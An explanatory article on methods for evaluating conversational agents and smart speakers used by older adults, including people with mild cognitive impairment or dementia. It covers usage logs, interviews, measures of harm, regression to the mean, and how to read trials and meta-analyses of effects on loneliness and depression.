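Many older participants need someone to read the questions aloud or tick the boxes, and this can change their answers. Ruth may not want to tell her daughter that she often feels left out, or to criticise the speaker in front of the person who installed it. If she fills in the first form alone and the second with her daughter, any change in her score may not be due to the speaker. The same helper should be there both times, read the questions as printed and have no connection with the agent's maker. The study should record how much help each person had.

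### When a carer answers for someone with dementia

The System Usability Scale (SUS) offers five degrees of agreement, which can be too many for someone with dementia. *Developing a Dyadic Immersive Virtual Environment Technology Intervention* describes a study that changed the answers to yes or no so that more people with dementia could answer for themselves. This seems worth the loss of detail, but the results can't be compared directly with ordinary SUS scores. If the total still runs from 0 to 100, each of the ten questions is worth ten points, all of which depend on a single yes or no. There is also little evidence on how well the SUS works in advanced dementia, according to the same paper.

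Eventually a carer may have to answer for the participant. A wife can report fairly well on what she sees, such as whether her husband uses the speaker or gets upset with it. She can only guess whether he feels lonely, and her tiredness may influence her guess. If the speaker makes her day easier, she may also rate his life as better than he would.

Researchers can keep asking both the older person and the carer for as long as possible, and report their answers separately. They should also tell the carer whether to give a personal opinion or predict what the older person would say. Switching from the older person's answers to the carer's halfway through a study is the worst option, because the switch alone could look like an improvement or a decline.

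Similar group averages don't show that people with MCI and their care partners agree within each pair. In the 2022 medication study, people with MCI gave the reminder system an average SUS score of 84.7, and their care partners gave it 86.2. The averages could be just as close if one person with MCI gave it 95 and their care partner gave it 75, while another pair gave the reverse scores.

### What a count of interactions rewards

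In their ten-week deployments with 26 pairs, Zubatiy and colleagues at first treated frequent use as success, as earlier researchers studying smart speakers had done. They counted commands, including reminders that people had set for later, and compared each deployment with the previous ones. The 9,328 interactions averaged about five per pair per day. The team also sorted the interactions by complexity, from built-in functions such as the weather, through personal ones such as reminders, to add-ons such as games.

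The interaction counts sometimes conflicted with what people said in interviews. Some heavy users were unhappy because much of their use consisted of repeated attempts to get the speaker to do something. The counts included failed exchanges, such as one in which a person mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, and the speaker replied, "I don't know how to help with that."

Suppose three speakers each receive 50 different requests in a week.

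| What happens | Turns logged | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker fulfils every request at once | 50 | 50 |
| The speaker needs 1.6 attempts per request on average | 80 | 50 |
| The speaker fails at 20 requests, and people give up on them after one try | 50 | 30 |

If success is measured only by the number of turns, a speaker that needs an average of 1.6 attempts per request scores 60% higher than one that gets every request right the first time, even though the extra turns only waste people's time. A speaker that people give up on after one failed attempt scores the same as the perfect one.

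Grouping repeated attempts into one request, as Mahmood and colleagues did with Alexa, solves much of this problem. Software can help find the repeats. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses repeated prompts and requests for clarification as signs that a conversation is difficult, but not as direct measures of mental effort. Repeats are even harder to interpret when someone has MCI, since they may ask again simply because they have forgotten the answer.

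### A reminder that people rated highly and mostly ignored

Seven of the pairs also used MATCHA, an add-on for their Google speakers that asked at set times whether the person with MCI had taken their medication. They tried it for four weeks, the team revised it, and five pairs used it for another 16 weeks. After the first four weeks, the participants gave it an average SUS score of about 85, but they had answered only 84 of its 476 check-ins (18%), so the high usability score did not reflect how much they used it.

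In the later phase, the remaining pairs answered 760 of 1,120 check-ins, or 68%. Mathur and colleagues attribute the rise to revisions, such as on-screen buttons and more time to reply, and to growing familiarity. Two pairs had also left, one of which had found five check-ins a day tiresome. Without those two, the early response rate would have been 27%, so their departure explains about 9 points of the 50-point rise.

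The number of check-ins also matches the timetable exactly, at 17 a day for 28 days and then 10 a day for 112 days. This suggests the team calculated the totals from people's medication schedules. If so, a check-in that never sounded because the internet was down would count as ignored.

The early log recorded some successful reminders as failures. When people replied that they were taking their tablets now, MATCHA said it didn't understand, and the log recorded the answer as "unknown". The team discovered this by reading the replies and added a category for such answers.

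Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*, reviewed the 844 exchanges from both phases and classed 324 (38%) as conversational breakdowns. The most common type, with 220 cases, involved the past. For example, people asked whether they had taken a tablet that morning, and MATCHA couldn't answer because it kept no record of earlier conversations. Missing explanations accounted for 139 cases, unnatural or unhelpful wording for 126, and losing track of the conversation for 68, with some exchanges counted under more than one type.

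Something went wrong in these 38% of interactions. Zubatiy and colleagues describe them as arising from breakdowns, but many would have taken place anyway, as a scheduled check-in would even if MATCHA handled it badly.

The percentage also depends on what counts as a breakdown. The 2025 paper counts any reply that falls short of what the person expected, so people who expected the speaker to remember the previous day's conversation raised the figure. Mahmood and colleagues used different categories when they found errors in one in four turns with Alexa, so the two figures don't show that MATCHA was worse. Two researchers sorted the MATCHA breakdowns together, so it is hard to know how often they would have agreed working separately.

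### When the agent speaks first

Counting is even harder with Robin, the LLM agent that Zubatiy and colleagues are now testing in an assisted living community. Suppose Robin tells Ruth at nine o'clock that it will rain and that the choir meets at two, and she doesn't reply. The log would look the same whether she had heard all she needed, had stopped listening weeks ago, or was in the shower.

Other evidence can help explain a silence, but each kind has a drawback. A motion sensor could show that Ruth was in the room, but she may not want one. The choir's attendance list could show that she went, but she might have gone even without the message. Asking her to say "thanks" after every check-in would show that she had heard it, but this chore would mainly benefit the researchers. Robin could instead ask for a reply only when one matters, such as after a medication reminder, and the team could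 ask about the other messages in its weekly conversations with participants.

The team now looks at the number of turns per conversation with Robin, which sometimes reaches dozens. This measure has much the same flaw as the old one. People may keep talking because they enjoy it or because the agent keeps missing the point. A former English teacher said that Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a website of study guides, but that conversation might look successful in a log.

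### Should interviews come first?

Zubatiy and colleagues now recommend prioritizing interviews and other qualitative feedback over numbers. They argue that their measures mostly suited researchers, while participants described their experience in terms of relief, companionship, trust and independence, never counts or completed tasks. The team sees little alternative for an agent like Robin, since researchers can't tell from a log whether a message helped someone or went unheard.

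Interviews can mislead because people are often polite about an agent, and some blame themselves when it fails. One care partner in the MATCHA study said, "We just need to know the right words and timings." People with memory problems may also find it hard to describe what happened three weeks ago. Interview findings are also hard to compare across studies. If one team reports "a sense of relief" and another "a feeling of support", readers can't tell which agent helped people more.

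The team's experience suggests that logs and interviews work best together. The interviews in the 2022 paper were largely favourable, and the last round included only the five pairs who had stayed. The team had to go back to the logs to see how often MATCHA had failed. They then interviewed participants again about those failures, and the 2025 paper contains much sharper criticism. A man who had left after four weeks said MATCHA "felt like talking to a wall sometimes". Reading the logs first gives interviewers something specific to ask about, and people find it easier to criticise a particular conversation than a system the research team created.

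People's behavior after the study can also show whether they meant their praise. All five remaining pairs said they wanted to keep MATCHA, and they were still using it after about 55 weeks, which politeness alone is unlikely to explain.

To compare agents, researchers can ask the same few questions in every interview and have someone who didn't build the agent conduct the interviews. They can also ask each participant at the start what they want from the agent. If a participant wants to stop worrying about her medication, how much she worries is a better measure of success than how often she talks to the agent.

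### Did the agent deliver the programme?

People can rate an agent as useful even when it leaves out much of the content it was supposed to deliver. Viranda and colleagues checked 449 of ARC's sessions for required content, such as drawing out a person's reasons for wanting to change or helping them make a plan. ARC delivered more than 90% of this content in its health check-ins, but only 59% in sessions on social life and 54% in sessions on physical health. Participants still gave it average usefulness ratings of 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5.

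Participants also felt that ARC tailored its conversations to them, rating this nearly 4 out of 5. But its replies were only slightly more similar to a participant's own background information than to other people's (a difference of 0.08 standard deviations). General remarks about sleep or memory may feel personal to someone worried about them. Similarity of wording is also a crude measure, since it may not detect when an agent slows down or simplifies its language for a particular person.

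A trial that finds no benefit is hard to interpret unless researchers also measured how much of the intended advice the agent delivered. If people walked no more after using ARC, the advice might be ineffective, or ARC might have left out the parts that would have worked.

The delivery figures are also somewhat uncertain. Three researchers coded 60 sessions by hand, and an LLM then applied their rules to the full set. To check the LLM, the team compared its coding with human judgements of 12 further conversations. Agreement on required content was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but with so few conversations the true figure could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.91. The coding shows only whether ARC covered a topic, not how well it did so or whether the person understood.

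The kitchen speaker's delivery of reminders is simpler to check. The company needs to know whether each one played on time, was loud enough for Ruth to hear and named the right tablet.

### Measuring harm

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Conversational Agents for Chronic Diseases*, reviewed 36 studies, which most often measured acceptability and effectiveness. They call for future studies to also measure cost, efficiency and productivity. Harm should be measured separately too, because the average result can be good even when a few people are worse off.

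**Wrong advice.** A pharmacist or nurse can read a random sample of conversations and rate how serious each mistake is. Finding rare mistakes takes a large sample. If a pharmacist finds nothing dangerous in 300 independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. For someone who talks to the agent twice a day, that would mean a dangerous answer every 50 days on average.

An evaluation must also measure the specific harm a design is meant to prevent. A reminder can lead someone with MCI to take the same tablets twice because they don't remember the first time. MATCHA asked people whether they had taken their medication instead of simply telling them to take it, partly to prevent this. Mathur and colleagues conclude that this may have reduced the risk, but logs, usability scores and interviews can't confirm that it did. Counting missed doses wouldn't confirm it either,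 because that doesn't detect extra doses.

**Distress.** For every session, ARC's software produced a summary with a distress rating and a safety assessment. Automatic flags like these let a team respond quickly, but they can miss someone who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. People should therefore check some of the sessions the software did not flag. They could also phone participants the next day, because an upsetting conversation about the past may affect someone after the session ends.

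**Dependence.** One woman with mild cognitive impairment said that because MATCHA would ask about her pills, she felt "less pressure to remember my routine". This is a benefit as long as the speaker works. Researchers could test how well people manage without it during a planned break, while a care partner or nurse checks that nobody misses an important dose. They can also log how often people correct a mistaken reminder. Some MATCHA users often questioned its check-ins, while others assumed they were always right.

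Someone who chats with an agent every evening may have less contact with other people, for instance by phoning her sister less often. Researchers can ask participants about calls and visits before and during the deployment, but the numbers vary so much that a small study may not detect a large drop. The BOCCO emo trial, for example, could not rule out a loss of more than seven contacts a month compared with the control group. Researchers should also ask who the contacts were with, because an extra call from the device's helpline doesn't replace one from a sister.

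## How can a study tell whether the agent caused a change?

Suppose a company gives 40 lonely people a kitchen speaker each, and three months later their average score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale has fallen from 52 to 45. The speaker's effect is the difference between how these people scored at three months and how they would have scored without it. Measuring one group before and after doesn't reveal how they would have scored without the speaker, so the company can't tell how much of the seven-point drop the speaker caused.

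### Why lonely people often improve anyway

Part of the fall in loneliness scores is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of a group chosen for extreme scores to score closer to average next time. A loneliness score reflects temporary things, such as a cold or a cancelled visit, as well as a person's usual state. People who score high at screening include unusually many who are having a bad week, and most of those people will score lower three months later, when they are having an ordinary week.

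The expected second score is

population mean + *r* × (first score − population mean)

where *r* is the correlation between the two tests. Suppose older people in the area average 40, the correlation is 0.7 and the recruits average 52. Without any treatment, they should average 40 + 0.7 × 12 = 48.4 at the second test. About half of the company's seven points would have appeared even if the speakers had stayed in their boxes. With a correlation of 0.5, the group would fall by six points without treatment, and with 0.9 by only about one.

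People's scores tend to regress towards the average of the group they came from. Suppose people who live alone average 45. If the company recruits people because they live alone, without looking at their scores, a group that starts at 45 shouldn't regress. But some regression can occur even without a minimum score for entry, because people often volunteer when they feel at their worst.

The company can reduce the problem by testing people twice before handing out the speakers and using the second test as the starting point. In the example, the second test would average about 48.4. But this doesn't rule out the other explanations. In a study that runs from January to April, scores may change because spring arrives. A woman who lives alone gets a long installation visit and a weekly call from a friendly researcher, which might make her less lonely even if the speaker didn't work. People who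 agree to try something for loneliness may also expect it to help, which can change how they feel, or at least how they fill in the form.

A before-and-after comparison can also hide a benefit. Frail people in a care home may get worse over the months, so an agent that keeps their mood steady could be helping them a lot.

A randomly assigned comparison group goes through the same spring and regresses towards the mean by about the same amount. If the speaker group falls from 52 to 45.4 and the comparison group from 52 to 48.4, the estimated effect is 3 points rather than 6.6. In the BOCCO emo trial, the group without a robot improved by only 0.6 points, which showed that a simple before-and-after comparison would have slightly overstated the benefit.

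### Two reviews with opposite signs

Two meta-analyses from 2026, which pool results from several studies, handle this problem differently. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, by Satake and colleagues, pools changes over time within the groups that used an agent. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, by Gou and colleagues, pools differences between groups in randomised trials.

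| | Satake and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same people before and after | Two groups after the intervention |
| Loneliness (95% confidence interval) | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), ten studies | −0.67 (−2.57 to 1.23), three trials |
| Depression (95% confidence interval) | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.60), nine studies | −0.25 (−0.48 to −0.02), seven trials |
| Sign that means improvement | Positive | Negative |

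Both reviews report effect sizes, which put results from different questionnaires on a common scale. Satake and colleagues divide the average improvement by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. If people improve by four points on average and their changes have a standard deviation of ten, the effect size is 0.4. Gou and colleagues subtract the comparison group's final average from the agent group's and standardise the difference, with a slight correction for small samples. Lower scores mean less loneliness or depression, so a negative result in their review favours the agent. The two reviews' estimates therefore have opposite signs, but all four point towards improvement.

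Subtracting 0.25 from 0.46 doesn't show how much of the improvement in depression the agents caused and how much came from things like regression to the mean, because the reviews cover different studies and divide by different standard deviations.

Satake and colleagues had planned to compare groups, but at most six of their 17 studies provided enough data. They warn that regression to the mean and other influences could have affected their pooled changes, and note that the few controlled trials showed small differences between groups. In the invented example, if loneliness scores in the population have a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of the recruits' individual changes would be about seven. A fall of 3.6 points from regression alone would then count as an effect size of about 0.5, which is larger than the pooled result of 0.35 for loneliness. The real studies may not have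 selected such lonely people, and ten of the 17 recruited people who lived alone, which doesn't by itself cause regression. Still, an agent that had no effect could easily produce the pooled result.

None of the studies in the pooled analysis found that people got worse, but this would also happen if every study had the same bias towards favourable results. The reviewers' checks for publication bias can't detect a shared bias, because they look for missing unfavourable results.

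The size of the effect also depends on the assumed correlation between scores before and after. None of the studies reported this correlation, so Satake and colleagues assumed it was 0.5. They report that the results were stable at 0.3 and 0.7. By their definition, though, an effect of 0.35 should keep its direction but change to roughly 0.30 or 0.45, respectively, if the spread of scores stays the same.

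Depression scores fell by an average of 1.3 points on the 15-point Geriatric Depression Scale in the seven studies with usable figures. Satake and colleagues call this modest because it is below the smallest detectable change, about 1.95 points, but that threshold applies to one person's score, not to a group's average. The bigger doubt is whether the agents caused the fall.

### Which agents and which people?

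Randomised comparisons deal with most of these problems, but the trials that Gou and colleagues pooled are poorly suited to showing whether talking to an agent helps. The largest, with 142 people, tested cognitive training software on a computer. At least two others tested PARO, a robotic seal that responds to people but doesn't converse.

The populations also differ. Five of Gou and colleagues' eight trials were in people with MCI or dementia, whereas Satake and colleagues excluded such trials.

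The reduction in depression came mostly from the training programmes. Interventions focused on cognitive training or stimulation had a pooled effect of −0.40, while those focused on companionship had one of −0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.33. Gou and colleagues conclude that the cognitive programmes produced greater reductions, but the companionship interval includes −0.40, so companions could be just as effective. Even so, the overall effect of −0.25 is weak support for selling a conversational speaker as a treatment for low mood.

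### Why three trials settle so little

The loneliness estimate of −0.67 would be a large benefit if accurate, equal to nearly seven points on a version of the UCLA scale with a standard deviation of 10. But the confidence interval runs from about 26 points better to 12 points worse on that scale, which includes almost any effect an agent could plausibly have.

The pooled margin of error is 1.9, mostly because the three trials disagreed so much. Gou and colleagues estimate that 89% of the variation between the trials' results reflects real differences rather than chance. The number of people is a smaller factor. Together the trials had 95 people in each group, and a single trial of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.3.

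With only three trials, it is also hard to tell how much the results of such trials usually vary. The reviewers allowed for this with the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which here multiplies the standard error by 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. Even with 1.96, the interval would still include zero, running from about −1.54 to 0.20.

Gou and colleagues also left out each trial in turn and never found a significant result. They take this as evidence that no single trial drove their conclusion. But with only two trials left, the multiplier rises to 12.7, so hardly any pair of trials could have produced a significant result.

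These trials can't tell us whether agents reduce loneliness, and the interval easily includes the modest benefit in the BOCCO emo trial. Rather than conclude that the question is still open, Gou and colleagues offer reasons why agents might not reduce loneliness, such as the difficulty of building real give-and-take with a machine. Those reasons may be correct, but the trials haven't yet shown that agents fail to reduce it.

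The three trials also made different comparisons. One compared PARO with a control group. In another, by Shade and colleagues, both groups used a voice assistant. Only the third, CARESSES, compared a talking agent with no agent. The review's totals match if the review used only 22 of that trial's participants.

Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) measured loneliness on a scale from 8 to 32 in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*. The average in the main robot group fell from 14.9 to 14.3, while the average under usual care rose from 15.7 to 16.5. The effect is about 0.1 if calculated as Satake and colleagues do, because the robot group barely changed. It is about −0.5 if calculated from the final scores, as Gou and colleagues do. But the groups already differed by 0.8 points before anyone met the robot, which accounts for part of the 2.2-point gap between the final scores. Random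 assignment makes groups equal only on average, and groups of 12 and 10 can easily differ at the start. Papadopoulos and colleagues adjusted for the starting scores and found no significant difference in loneliness.

### What should the comparison group get?

A trial measures an agent's effect relative to what the comparison group received, so the same agent can appear to have a large benefit in one trial and none in another.

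| The comparison group gets | What a difference can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, or usual care | Whether the whole package helps, including visits and novelty | People may be disappointed to miss out |
| The agent later (a waiting list) | Much the same, for as long as they wait | People may put off looking for other help, and the comparison ends when they get the agent |
| A simpler device or version | Whether the extra features help | It can't show whether either version is better than nothing |
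| Human contact | Whether the agent does better or worse than a person | It is expensive, and people and agents differ in many ways at once |

CARESSES used two of these comparisons at once. The trial took place in nine care homes, eight in England and one in Japan, with residents who identified as English, Indian or Japanese. Those assigned to a robot had six sessions with Pepper, a four-foot humanoid, over two weeks. In each session, which lasted up to three hours, they could talk to it, play games, listen to music or call relatives. In the full version, the robot began with information about the resident's culture. The limited version began without it, so it might ask an English resident about sumo wrestling, but it also adapted to the person's answers over time. A third group received only usual care.

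The main positive result was on a scale of emotional wellbeing from 0 to 100.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full robot (12 people) | 83.0 | 89.3 | +6.3 |
| Limited robot (11 people) | 74.2 | 74.9 | +0.7 |
| Usual care (10 people) | 82.8 | 67.6 | −15.2 |

The difference between the full robot and usual care was significant (p = .019), but about 70% of the gap came from the decline under usual care. The standard deviation in the usual-care group more than doubled, from 13 to 30, which suggests that a few residents became much unhappier while others changed little. In a group of ten, one person whose score drops by 80 points lowers the average by eight.

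If the residents without a robot were going to decline anyway, the robot may have protected the others from the same decline. But Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that some residents who wanted a robot may have felt worse when they saw their neighbours get one. In that case, part of the apparent benefit comes from harm the trial did to the comparison group. A waiting list might have reduced the disappointment. Assigning whole homes instead of individual residents would have prevented residents from seeing their neighbours get a robot, but it would require many more homes.

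The significant results could also be due to chance. The paper's main tables report 24 comparisons between robot users and usual care, across 12 outcomes. Two are significant, both for emotional wellbeing, and they share participants because one uses the full-robot group and the other combines both robot groups. With 24 tests, about one should be significant by chance alone.

Comparing the two robot groups is fairer, because both had the same machine, visits and novelty. But this comparison tests only whether the cultural information helped. With 23 people, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

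Middlesex University's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020), a press release about the trial, describes a "small but positive impact on loneliness severity" among users, but the paper reports no significant effect on loneliness. The press release also describes a significant improvement in users' mental health. The rise in wellbeing among people with the full robot was not significant on its own, but the difference between them and a group whose wellbeing fell was significant.

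### Two groups with Alexa

*Evaluating Older Adults' Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions* (Shade, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite problem. Its comparison is fair but can't answer the question most readers will ask. The trial's 50 participants, whose average age was 79, lived alone, had chronic pain and had never used a voice assistant. They were supposed to start a routine with Alexa every morning and evening for 12 weeks.

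A computer randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a routine. The standard version had a general greeting, a meditation, a game, music and jokes. The enhanced version greeted people by name and tailored the meditation to their pain and the music and games to their tastes. The enhanced group started 75% of their routines, compared with 60% in the standard group. The enhanced group also rated usability higher, at 74.5 out of 100 compared with 66.3. Because people were assigned at random, the personalization is a good explanation for these differences, although the difference in use was only just significant (p = .048).

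According to *AI Useful in Helping Older Adults who Experience Pain and Depression* (2025), a University of Southern California summary of the trial's health results, both groups reported less loneliness, depression and interference from pain after 12 weeks. The summary credits the AI, but every participant had Alexa, so the trial can't show that the AI caused these improvements. Bennion and colleagues' comparison of two chatbots has the same limitation. Participants in the Alexa trial also kept the speaker and received $50 in gift cards, which may have led some of them to answer a little more favorably.

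The summary also reports that people in the enhanced group felt significantly less lonely. That would be true even if the standard group had improved almost as much and just missed significance. To show that personal routines reduce loneliness more, researchers have to test the difference between the groups. This can give a different result from testing each group's change separately. In CARESSES, total mental health scores fell significantly under usual care and rose slightly with the full robot, but the difference between those groups was not significant (p = .065).

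An earlier report on the same trial, Shade, Yan and colleagues' *Interactive Voice Assistant Routines* (2023), covers the first 37 participants. Their average pain fell from 3.60 to 3.19, with no significant difference between the groups. The authors call the overall fall significant, but by their figures it is significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that pain got worse. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about .07.

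Personalising the routines may still help, even though the groups didn't differ. Even the full trial, with about 25 people per group, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and the effects of two versions of the same routine are unlikely to differ by that much. Studies that use a simpler device as the comparison often have this problem, because the more the two versions have in common, the smaller the difference and the larger the trial needed to detect it.

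*Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared voice assistants with and without video. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, a 2025 review, reports that the median loneliness score fell by 0.45 in the video group and 0.15 in the audio group, a significant difference. This suggests that adding video reduced loneliness more than audio alone, but the study again had no group without a device.

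The company should therefore choose a comparison that matches its claim. If it wants a council to buy speakers for people who currently get nothing, usual care is a sensible comparison, and it doesn't matter much whether the benefit comes from conversation or from the installer's visit, provided the council will pay for the visit too. If the company claims that conversation reduces loneliness, the comparison group should get the same speaker, visits and reminders, but no conversation. A trial could include both comparisons, though it would need far more than the 33 people in CARESSES.

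### What can still be blinded?

In a drug trial, a dummy pill can keep patients from knowing which treatment they are taking, but people given a robot know that they have it. They may expect to feel better, while those without one may expect no improvement or feel left out.

Blinding the people who measure the outcome doesn't remove all bias, because participants report their own loneliness and know whether they had the robot. An interviewer who doesn't know who had it can still avoid nudging people towards a cheerful answer. None of the 17 studies in Satake and colleagues' review had blinded outcome assessment.

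Researchers can hide which version of an agent people have. In CARESSES, neither the residents who had a robot nor the care home staff knew whether it was the full or the limited version. After two weeks, residents rated the robots' cultural competence at 22.4 and 21.3 out of 28. The similar ratings suggest that the blinding worked, but perhaps partly because the two robots weren't very different to talk to. Researchers can check the blinding directly by asking participants at the end which version they think they had.

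The Shade trial had no blinding, according to trials.co's *The Loneliness Epidemic Tailoring Interventions to Reduce Loneliness and Pain* (2022), a copy of its registry entry. The researchers could have partly blinded participants by describing the study on the consent form as a comparison of two sets of routines, without saying that one was personalised. Someone who heard "good morning" every day would then have had little reason to think she had the lesser version. The registry entry's title would be a poor choice for the form because it reveals what the researchers hope to reduce.

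Several other steps are possible in almost any trial:

- An interviewer from outside the team can collect the final answers, after someone else has removed the device and asked the participant not to mention it. People will sometimes let it slip, so the interviewer should record when that happens.
- Raters can score recordings of people talking about their week, with any mention of the agent cut out.
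- The statistician can work with groups labelled A and B until the analysis is complete.
- Pedometers and pill counts don't depend on how people wish to answer, although someone who expects to walk more may still do so.

It also helps to ask all participants how much they expect to improve, just after they learn which group they are in. If people with the speaker expect to improve a lot and people on the waiting list expect no improvement, a small difference in loneliness three months later is weak evidence that the speaker itself helped.

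### Do people who use the agent more benefit more?

Trials are expensive, and companies already have logs from thousands of customers, so researchers can instead check whether people who talk to the agent more are less lonely. Such a link does not by itself show that the agent reduced loneliness. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes a study that surveyed 291 smart-speaker users twice and linked heavier use with less loneliness.

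Measuring loneliness twice is better than measuring it once because researchers can account for how lonely each person was at the start, but it still doesn't show what caused the change. A man recovering from a hip operation might talk to his smart speaker more because he has more energy, and feel less lonely because he can get to the café again.

The Shade trial shows how personality could produce a link between using Alexa more and being less lonely. More extraverted participants started more routines, and the same paper cites a meta-analysis in which lonelier people tended to be less extraverted. Heavy users would therefore tend to be less lonely even if the routines had no effect.

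*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, November 2026) illustrates several more problems. The survey covered 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom had used a chatbot for company or emotional support in the previous three months. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, users averaged 5.0 and nonusers 5.9. Adjusting for factors such as age, health, education and contact with family and friends widened the gap to about 1.2 points. The gap was largest among people with few human contacts.

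Users were better educated than nonusers and more confident with smartphones. Statistical adjustment can account for differences like these if researchers have measured them well, but not for unmeasured ones, such as how lonely people were before they first tried a chatbot. Deeply lonely people may be less likely to try one than mildly lonely people because they have less energy for new things.

The definition of a user could also create a difference in loneliness between users and nonusers. A woman who tried a chatbot, found it didn't comfort her and stopped using it would count as a nonuser. If the loneliest people are disappointed most often and quit, the remaining users will be less lonely on average, even though the chatbot has helped nobody.

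Among the users, loneliness was about 0.75 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence on the chatbot. Dependence may increase loneliness, or lonely people may be more likely to become dependent, so this result doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely. Nor does the first result prove that they help. How often people used the chatbot had no clear association with loneliness.

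To test whether the agent caused a change, Chen, Yang and Chang suggest following people over time and running trials that compare community support plus AI with the same support alone or with extra human contact. The comparison with extra human contact would especially help a community centre decide whether to spend its money on tablets or on visitors.

Researchers can make the same mistake in a randomised trial if they compare heavy and light users within the agent group. Participants chose how much to talk to the agent, so their level of use was not randomly assigned. For example, if a woman stops using the speaker because she is depressed, her data will make light use look harmful.

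A company with many customers could use random encouragement instead. Suppose it sends a randomly chosen half of them an automatic message every week suggesting a chat. Of those who get the message, 70% talk to the speaker regularly, compared with 40% of the others, and their average loneliness score is 0.6 points lower. If the message affects loneliness only by getting people to talk to the speaker, the extra 30% must account for the whole difference, so regular use lowered their loneliness by an average of about two points (0.6 ÷ 0.3). The message should be automatic and rather dull, because a friendly phone call could reduce loneliness by itself. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the company would need more than 4,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.6 points.
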